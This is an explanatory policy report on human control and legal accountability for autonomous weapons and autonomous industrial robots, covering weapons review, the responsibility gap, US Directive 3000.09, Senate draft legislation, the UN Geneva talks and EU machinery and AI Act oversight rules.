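Some parties have also recorded how they understand the treaty. Austria, for example, will judge a commander's decision by the information actually available when the commander made it, which is a fair protection against hindsight. But the decision to use an autonomous weapon can come hours before the strike, and a commander could use the same rule to excuse not checking for new information in the meantime.

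### Reviewing a weapon whose software keeps changing

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States outside the treaty can do the same by choice. Wood and Hamilton (2026) note in *Winning by the Rules* that the United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. A reviewer considers the weapon's normal and expected uses, so a favourable review does not make every later attack lawful.

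The reviewer has to be able to predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC argues that a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is unlawful in itself, because using it amounts to blind firing. It thinks weapons that keep learning after activation are likely to be unlawful for this reason.

Updates complicate legal review even if the weapon learns nothing in flight. According to the ICRC, a state must carry out a new review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Correcting the battery gauge would not require one, but retraining the recognition model would. Wood and Hamilton explain that armies have good reason to retrain often, since models benefit from recent data from the theatre of war. But testing can take longer than the developer needs to produce the next version. If a review takes six weeks and the developer retrains every two weeks,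 the reviewed version will be three versions old when it passes. Small changes in the training data can also alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

The amount of testing required is also a problem. To be 95% confident that a weapon mistakes no more than 0.5% of civilian vehicles for targets, testers need about 600 encounters without a mistake. If the model is retrained, they need another 600, because the old results apply to the earlier version. Tests in good light would also show little about how the weapon performs in snow.

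Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that the review runs alongside development and finds a defect before engineers have built several versions on top of it. Companies could use these advisers as they saw fit. The arrangement may well produce better weapons, but an adviser whom the company can ignore is a weak check on it, and somebody outside must still be able to refuse an update. An army could also keep the last approved version on its drones until the next one passes, but its soldiers would then fight with an older model, which may make more mistakes.

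### From the operator to the manufacturer

Suppose the drone over the river crossing destroys a minibus and kills nine civilians. A criminal court would ask what the accused intended and knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires that a person intended the result or was aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The Protocol describes its gravest breaches as acts committed "wilfully", and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted that word to include recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk. Judges at the International Criminal Court have mostly refused to accept recklessness as sufficient.

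| The person who launched the drone | Mental element | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | Intent | War crime |
| Knew that the target profile would match minibuses on that road | Knowledge | War crime |
| Knew that the drone often confused minibuses with army vehicles, and took the chance | Recklessness | War crime on the Yugoslav tribunal's reading, but probably not at the International Criminal Court |
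| Had not read the warning in the manual | Negligence | Military discipline, but rarely a conviction for a war crime |
| Had no way to foresee the mistake | None | No individual guilt |

An operator who only supervises the drone answers for what they could see and do. Jensen discusses an F-16 pilot who bombs a target in bad weather without doing any legal analysis, relying on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. The pilot has to take only the precautions that are feasible from the cockpit. In the same way, a drone operator fails in a duty by letting an attack continue after seeing children on the screen, but not if the screen went dark ten seconds before they appeared.

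A commander can be guilty because of their own order to launch, in which case the table applies. A commander can also be guilty under the doctrine of command responsibility, which concerns the crimes of subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, examine each element of the doctrine: the superior's relationship to a subordinate, what the commander knew or should have known, the duty to prevent or repress the crime, and causality. "Should have known" is a much lower threshold than intent. But the doctrine ordinarily requires that a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. If the soldier who launched it was only careless, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for.

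The state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation if they violate the Protocol. Nobody has to prove intent, so the state must also pay for violations caused by carelessness. It may not have to pay for the unforeseeable mistake in the last row of the table, because a civilian death is not a violation if the attacker obeyed the rules and took every feasible precaution. The families of the nine passengers might then have no legal claim against anyone.

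Manufacturers are the hardest to hold accountable. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and prosecutors would have to show that an engineer knowingly helped with a crime. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision shields contractors from many lawsuits if they built equipment to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) criticizes the latest text from the UN's expert group for also giving companies no responsibility.

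### Whether there is a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), a paper about learning machines in general. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. Neither the maker nor the user can do this with a machine that learns from experience, so he concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

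Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. He argued that blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that the machine would make choices they could not predict, as would blaming the commander, whose orders did not determine the attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

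Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the laws of war, replied that people can be responsible for an attack even if they did not control it as it happened. Those who program the weapon or decide to send it can be held responsible, and so can their superiors if they knew or should have known that it would be used criminally. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher defended autonomous weapons against a critical 2012 report by Human Rights Watch. Schmitt's argument works for weapons with a fixed target profile, which most of those in service have. The person who sends such a weapon knows, or can find out, what it attacks, and is in much the same position as someone who fires any other weapon.

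Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks the reply fails for drones that fly on after jamming has cut their links. He asks who intended the deaths of three civilians whom a Russian drone killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, when its operators had selected a category of target, not a victim. That alone does not show a gap in responsibility, because a gunner who deliberately shells a residential district has not selected a victim either and is still a war criminal. He is much more convincing when he argues that after a jammed flight, investigators may be unable to establish what the drone detected or aimed at. SIPRI (2022) treats investigating such violations as a separate problem, and states can hardly meet their legal duty to repress grave breaches without records.

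The responsibility gap is widest for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, but the ICRC considers any use of such a weapon unlawful. If the ICRC is right, whoever launches one has broken the law before it selects a target, and the state must answer for that. The person who launched it may still escape criminal liability. Under the Protocol, an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive harm, and someone who can't predict what the weapon will do may not know that. The gap is therefore narrower in law than Matthias and Sparrow suggest. Sparrow's moral objection still applies, because compensation from a state doesn't make any particular person answerable for a death.

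Jensen holds that there is no gap if planners, commanders, reviewers and developers share the responsibility. This doesn't help a prosecutor much, since each of them may have done something small and reasonable. His other suggestion, taken from the lawyer Laura Dickinson, is more useful. Armies can hold people to account through inquiries, sanctions and reforms that require no proof of criminal intent. They could, for example, remove a careless commander or withdraw the drone from service. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks these deaths call for a trial, but it does deal with negligence, which criminal courts mostly don't.

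### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would instead blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the operator of an automated system can likewise absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly with unreliable speed readings. A few accidents do not show how often blame shifts in this way, but the US Navy's first response to the collision of the USS *John S. McCain* fits the pattern well.

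Her warning applies to people who are in or on the loop but lack the time or information to exercise control. An overloaded operator who approves requests without checking them may approve a strike on a clinic. That is a serious mistake, but another officer decided how many requests the operator would receive, and an investigator should ask what that officer knew about the likely result.

The warning doesn't excuse a commander who freely chose to send out an unsupervised drone, since that commander had as much control as anyone. But it does affect how to read Schmitt's reply. If a headquarters has fixed the target profile, the area and the hours, the corporal who switches the drone on has deployed it only in the physical sense. Those who could have set these limits differently should answer for them.

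## What governments require of autonomous weapons

The laws of war do not specify how closely a person must control an autonomous weapon, so governments have taken their own positions. The United States allows such weapons, but senior officials must first approve most of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. All of them say that humans must remain responsible for the use of force, but they would treat some drones quite differently.

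### The American standard

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy. Its central rule is that designers must make weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It expressly covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets by themselves, and it governs how the department may develop and field them.

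*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the rule as requiring human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. On this reading, once a person has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy the weapon, it may operate autonomously and attack with nobody in or on the loop.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the department had copied the phrase from its 2012 directive without clarifying it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also notes the lack of a clear definition. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing a missile and a commander sending a drone towards a village make very different judgements. But the standard is hard to fail, because an officer who looks at the map for a minute before launching has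 exercised some judgement, and the directive sets no minimum for how much is enough.

The rules on controls and testing are firmer. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs by itself. They must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon with controls as confusing as the steering on the USS *John S. McCain* should not meet this standard. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.

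The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed robots and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to law enforcement and border control.

### At the edge of the area and the hour

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, but it sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres. If the weapon cannot stay within the intended time and area, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Testing and training have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will meet these requirements.

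The drone that searches a box of 4 by 5 kilometres for tanks must stop at 08:00, when farm traffic begins. If it finds a tank at 07:57 and needs five minutes to get into position and strike, it must either give up the attack or request permission to continue. If the enemy is jamming the link, it can't request permission, so it must give up. The army loses a chance to destroy a tank, but otherwise the drone's two-hour limit would stop applying once it had found something to attack.

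The drone can obey an area limit only if it can determine its position accurately. Suppose it loses satellite positioning and estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error that grows to 2% of the distance flown. After 20 minutes at 25 metres a second, it has flown 30 kilometres and may be 600 metres from its estimated position. It could then be over the village that the commander excluded without its software detecting this. Keeping the estimated position at least 600 metres inside every edge of the box would prevent the drone from straying outside, but would cut the search area from 20 square kilometres to about 10.6. The village would also need a margin around it. Aborting the mission when satellite positioning fails is safer, but it allows an enemy to end the mission with a jammer.

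The main weakness of this rule is that it enforces the commander's limits but doesn't restrict what they can be. A commander who intends a weapon to search a whole province for two days complies with the rule if the weapon stays in the province and stops after two days. Other parts of the directive, and the laws of war, would have to prevent such a mission.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

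In the United States, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior defense officials before formal development and again before fielding. Both times, two of the three are the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

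Before development, the reviewers verify that the design allows for human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require a completed legal review and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

An approved weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to take it outside the original approval. Adding lorries to the targets of a drone approved for tanks would clearly require this. Retraining the same model on last month's images might not, although the department must still test the retrained model.

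Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that fire at objects to defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that fire at objects to defend unmanned vehicles and vessels.
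- Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as some kinds of jamming do.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An operator who fires a salvo of missiles at one column has therefore selected the targets, while a drone that searches its assigned area for any tank is autonomous and needs the review.

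Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The US Department of Defense still treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the only targets within the seeker's view are those the operator selected. This could cover a Brimstone missile fired into a kill box, if the operator knows which vehicles are there. But the department's directive sets no minimum probability, so a crew with poor information could claim the exemption for a missile that is really searching for targets.

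In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. Designers must still provide for human judgement and obey the law, but under a waiver the senior officials don't check that they have done so. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. Congress may therefore learn of a waiver only after the weapon has been in use for weeks.

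The department's leadership also wants AI adopted quickly. As Basumallik and colleagues recount, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo concerned military AI in general, but officials working under it may well judge more of their needs urgent.

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright. Reviewers can approve even a drone that selects and attacks people. The January 2023 version was still current in July 2026, when Basumallik and colleagues described it. Since fiscal year 2024, Congress has required the department to brief it within 30 days of any change to the directive. A revision may be coming, because the House version of the next defence act would order updates, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star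 Command for Autonomous Systems*.

### What the Senate committee wanted to add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 that would put much of the directive into law, so the department would need Congress to change those parts. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft favours autonomous weapons, with the committee urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it is also more specific about human control than the directive.

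The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and there must be a way to intervene or stop it. The weapon needs fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. It must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

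Manual control is the hardest of these to provide. The draft drew heavily on Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which would require manual control when an enemy jams, spoofs or otherwise degrades the autonomous system. But if jamming cuts the only link to a drone, nobody can fly it by hand. A crew inside a vehicle or a pilot connected by fibre-optic cable can still take over. For any other drone, the best available fail-safe is for it to abort the attack or return by itself, which is useful but isn't manual control.

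Kelly's bill avoids the difficulty by requiring supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable. A manufacturer could argue that intervention isn't appropriate for a drone designed without a link, so the wording could exempt the weapons that most need the rule. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee draft mentions no such qualifiers, but it may have left them out, and they would make the draft weaker.

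The records would only partly solve the problem Castellanos-Jankiewicz raised, that after a jammed flight nobody may know what the weapon detected. A drone that explodes on its target destroys whatever it has stored, and the jamming that made autonomy necessary may have kept it from sending anything back. Investigators would then have only the records kept on the ground, such as the software version, the target profile and the limits set at launch. Those would still be enough to establish who set the limits and whether they were reasonable.

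A repository would be useful because machine errors recur across units. Ten units may each see the same mistake once and dismiss it as a fluke, but someone with all ten reports would see the pattern. Kelly's bill would model the repository on aviation safety reporting. The repository would also include cases in which the weapon selected the wrong target but did not attack it, and would let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal.

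The committee would assign the testing to the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would struggle to test weapons whose software changes every few weeks, even if the law required it to.

The draft would also prohibit using autonomous systems and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from helping to target nuclear weapons, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The ban on launch decisions is the clearest rule in the draft because it names the action and allows no exception. But it only governs who decides, so it would not prevent automation bias in the people making the decision.

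It is unclear whether the final act contains equivalents of the requirements for intervention, records and a repository, so for now they are only proposals. In the June draft, the relevant parts were section 1647, on policy for autonomous weapons, and section 1653, on human oversight of the use of force, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The committee's bill stalled in July, when a motion to begin debating it won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated language of the act, and the House released a version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not yet settled everything.

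### What the Geneva conference decided

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that they postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

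Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. It is a step forward because the group now has to write rules instead of discussing what they might contain. But any state can still block a binding text in 2028. Delegates will also be drafting rules without knowing whether they will be binding, and a government may accept wording in a voluntary framework that it would oppose in a treaty.

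The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. If all of them belong to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, which isn't enough because the convention decides by consensus. Being open to negotiating doesn't commit a state to a strict treaty, so probably fewer than 98 would sign one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. These states mainly argued that the existing laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing law already governs the technology. It had argued in an earlier working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

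The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow others within strict limits. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argues for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots criticised the conference for delaying such a ban.

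Britain's position is between the American directive and the ICRC's proposals. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or control through operating limits people set beforehand. It did not see a need for new law at the time. British policy is close to American policy, but it more explicitly rules out weapons with no such involvement.

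### Judgement or control

The United States has objected to the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, its delegation argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, by pressing a button whenever the machine recommends a strike. Conversely, a guided missile may carry out a commander's intention better than an unguided shell, even though the missile steers itself. On this view, what matters is whether a person has made a considered decision about the use of force.

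This is a good objection to rules that only require a person to press a button. It is much weaker against meaningful human control, since an operator who approves strikes by reflex fails that standard too. The two standards differ most over how long one decision remains valid, and it is unclear from the American argument how considered judgement at 06:00 can cover what happens at 07:55, after the people in the area have moved.

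The practical effects of the directive and the ICRC's treaty proposals are easier to compare when both are applied to particular weapons. The results for the directive follow from its definitions and exemptions, and the results for the ICRC follow from its proposals.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing at missiles | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Allow, with limits and supervision |
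| Drone whose pilot confirms the target before the link drops | Semi-autonomous, so exempt from senior review | Do not treat as autonomous, since a person chose the target |
| Drone searching a box for tanks, with a live link | Requires senior review | Allow, with limits and supervision |
| The same drone without a link | Requires senior review | Require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup |
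| Drone that waits in cover and attacks soldiers | Requires senior review | Ban |

The two approaches agree about most of the weapons in the first three rows. For the last two, the ICRC has specific rules, while the American reviewers can use their own judgment. They might refuse a drone that attacks soldiers or approve it under restrictions as strict as any proposed in Geneva. An outsider cannot predict their decision from the text, and later officials could decide differently.

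In its 2025 draft, the UN expert group sought a compromise by using both sides' preferred terms, asking for human "judgement" and "control" appropriate to the context. The wording leaves open whether a person may ever launch a weapon that they cannot then stop.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every autonomous weapon. If using an unpredictable weapon is already unlawful, as the ICRC's own reading of those rules suggests, a treaty that prohibits it would seem to add little.

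A treaty would add agreement on what the laws of war require. Russia and the United States accept that these laws apply, but not everything the ICRC derives from them, and a commander cannot easily follow a rule whose meaning is in dispute. A treaty could, for example, set a maximum duration or require a person to keep watching, instead of leaving what is "feasible" open to argument.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would change the law. At present, soldiers who are still fighting are lawful targets, and no treaty forbids an autonomous weapon from attacking them if it can reliably spare those who surrender. Supporters of the ban doubt that these weapons can do so, but many would object even if they could, because they think a machine should never select a person to kill. Opponents who say existing law is sufficient have not answered that moral objection, since it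 is a reason for changing the law.

### Whether a person must be able to intervene after launch

The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements before the weapon does unacceptable damage, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. It also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. The principle does not specify who must deactivate the system or how soon. Although it seems to require a way to recall a weapon, the department could argue that a drone that switches itself off on leaving its area satisfies it.

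The ICRC says a person should be able to supervise the weapon and stop it in time. The Senate committee's draft is closer to this position than to the directive, at least if the draft has no exception for system design. The disagreement therefore also exists within the US government, because the committee, where the president's own party has a majority, has endorsed a version of the ICRC's demand.

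The argument against requiring that a person be able to intervene is that an enemy could then jam the links of the side that obeys and stop its weapons from attacking. This argument is strong for front-line drones but weak for a weapon that loiters over a large area for hours. A rule could therefore allow a weapon without a link to attack only for a few minutes, in a small area that somebody has just observed. This compromise would deal with the danger better than leaving "appropriate" undefined.

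### Whether rivals would comply

A government that expects its enemy to cheat will be reluctant to give up a useful weapon. Cheating is difficult to detect because autonomy lies mostly in software. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs its pilot's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the need for approval.

The ban on anti-personnel mines shows that a treaty can attract most of the world's states even if the United States, Russia and China stay out. Its supporters negotiated it outside the consensus forum. The treaty held well among states that did not expect to need mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia.

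Armies sometimes accept limits that their enemies have not accepted. The United States adopted its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 without any promise from Russia or China, partly because a weapon that attacks the wrong target may attack American troops. Commanders also have little reason to want unpredictable weapons, so self-interest would support a ban on them. A ban on weapons that target people would weaken an army more, especially one short of soldiers. Requiring a live link under heavy jamming would weaken it the most, and a government losing a war would be more likely to break this rule than the others.

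## Who answers for an industrial robot and what the rules require

Industrial safety law gives each company involved with a robot its own duties, and a company that neglects them breaks the law even if it meant no harm. Courts therefore seldom have to establish who intended the harm or knew it would happen, as a criminal court must when a weapon kills the wrong people. Several companies can be in breach over the same accident, so a plant rarely has the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias described. More often, each company assumes that another has dealt with the danger.

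### Four companies and a broken leg

The manufacturer designs and sells the robot. An integrator combines it with other equipment, such as an arm, for a particular job. The employer is the company whose workers are near the robot, and the duty holder runs the site. One company can have several of these roles. A plant is usually both the duty holder and the employer of its own staff, but contractors' workers have a different employer.

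In an invented accident, a gas plant sends a four-legged robot on its night round at 0.75 metres a second. The robot could originally stop within 0.4 metres. An integrator has since added an arm, and the heavier robot has to brake more gently to avoid toppling, so it now needs 0.6 metres. Nobody has measured the new stopping distance. The plant has let a contractor put up scaffolding along the route, and the sheeting hides a scaffolder from the robot's sensors until he is half a metre away. The robot brakes when it detects him but still knocks him down some steps, breaking his leg.

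Without the arm, the robot would have stopped 10 centimetres short of him. It would also have detected him much earlier if the sheeting had not been there. The operator could do nothing, because the robot covered the last half-metre in about a second, even while braking.

| Company | Main duty | What an investigator should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Design a safe robot and give accurate instructions | Did the manual warn that an arm lengthens the stopping distance? |
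| Integrator | Assess the robot and arm as one machine | Why did nobody measure the new stopping distance? |
| Contractor (the scaffolder's employer) | Assess the job and brief the workers | Did the scaffolder know that a robot would pass? |
| Plant (the duty holder) | Control the site and coordinate the work on it | Why did the permits allow both jobs on one route? |

The integrator and the plant bear the most responsibility here. The manufacturer has a good defence if the manual contained the warning, but a poor one if it approved an arm of that weight without mentioning the brakes.

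The main European law on the design of industrial robots is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It has no separate category for integrators. An integrator that sells the robot and arm as one machine under its own name counts as the manufacturer and has all of a manufacturer's duties.

A company that alters a robot already in service also becomes its manufacturer if it makes a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Adding an arm that could topple the robot may well qualify. If it does, and the plant's own engineers added the arm,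 the plant would have to assess the risks, compile the technical documents and declare that the machine meets the law. The change would not be a substantial modification if the original manufacturer had planned for such an arm and the engineers stayed within the manufacturer's limits.

Employers have separate duties. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work, an employer must ensure its workers' safety in every aspect related to the work. It keeps this duty even if it hires outside experts, and regardless of the workers' own obligations. Employers who share a site must cooperate on safety. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires companies to protect people they do not employ, so a British plant would owe a duty to the scaffolder directly.

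Contracts can determine which company pays another, but they don't cancel these duties. For example, Boston Dynamics, as the manufacturer, still takes responsibility for the design when it signs the EU declaration of conformity, whatever its lease requires of the customer.

The scaffolder may also claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. If several companies are liable, he can claim the full amount from any of them, and they settle their shares among themselves.

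### Stopping under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It doesn't cover weapons or machines specially designed for military or police use. It also excludes machinery on mobile offshore units, and nuclear machinery if complying might make the installation less safe.

Every machine within its scope needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and a stop command must take priority over a start command. Most machines also need an emergency stop, which a person triggers by hand to avert or reduce danger. It must work in every operating mode, act as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and stay engaged until somebody releases it. Releasing it must not restart the machine. The European Parliament and Council call emergency stops "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute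 for them", so a manufacturer cannot use one to replace a necessary safeguard.

These rules do not apply to a machine's travelling function. In the example, they cover the movement of the robot's arm but not its walking, which falls under separate rules for mobile machinery. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately in four situations:

- The driver loses control.
- The machine receives a stop signal.
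- The machine detects a fault in a safety-related part.
- No validation signal arrives within a specified time.

The Regulation doesn't set that time, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it in the risk assessment. The choice is difficult for a legged robot, which may fall if it stops too abruptly.

An autonomous mobile machine must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or be able to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby. It must do both if the risk assessment requires it. The robot in the accident had a detector, but its route made it nearly useless. A manufacturer can test a sensor before the sale but can't predict where a plant will hang sheeting.

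### What the supervisor must see and be able to do

The Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction by an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person, called the supervisor, monitor it remotely and give it limited orders. This puts a human on the loop, although the supervisor need not monitor the machine constantly.

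The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. A light that signals only a fault would hardly be enough if the supervisor also needs to know whether someone is standing beside the robot.

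The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and put it in a safe state, meaning the condition in which it does least harm. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working. These conditions make sense for starting and moving the machine, but read literally, they would also prevent a supervisor from stopping a robot whose camera had failed, which can't be what the legislators wanted. Another part of the Regulation requires that nothing impede a stop, and manufacturers should follow that requirement.

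The control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives the orders. If a supervisor tells the robot to walk and a worker steps in front of it, the robot must still detect the worker and stop.

The machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive. This rule could be a problem for Spot's automatic return, in which the robot walks back while cut off from its operator. Since the surveillance need not be permanent, a manufacturer could argue that a brief break in the link does not make the function inactive. That argument is plausible for a break of a few seconds, but much less so if the robot walks for several minutes while nobody can see or stop it.

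Machines that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy and whose behaviour evolves, for example through machine learning, must keep to their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. They must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These records could show what the robot detected before it hit the scaffolder, evidence that investigators may lack after a jammed drone explodes. But the Regulation requires them only so that authorities can check compliance, and it gives the scaffolder no right to see them.

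### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rule on human oversight in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Designers must ensure that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

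The article also requires the provider to supply the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias. It requires all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a robot that photographs gauges needs less oversight than one that works among people. Under a recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system should also, where appropriate, have built-in limits it cannot override.

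Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, AI in a robot counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is such a product itself, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. If the system relies on machine learning with evolving behaviour, machinery law requires an outside assessment, so both conditions are met. Software that only finds the quickest route between gauges would not usually be a safety component, unless its failure could endanger someone.

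For some machinery, the law lets the manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following approved standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would still treat the AI in such machinery as high-risk. This is the right approach, because the manufacturer's choice of assessment doesn't change the danger to workers.

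### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. Before the amendment, high-risk AI in a machine would have had to comply with both Article 14 of the AI Act and machinery law. The Act still determines whether the AI is high-risk, but Article 14 no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 14 and the Act's other rules for high-risk AI, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

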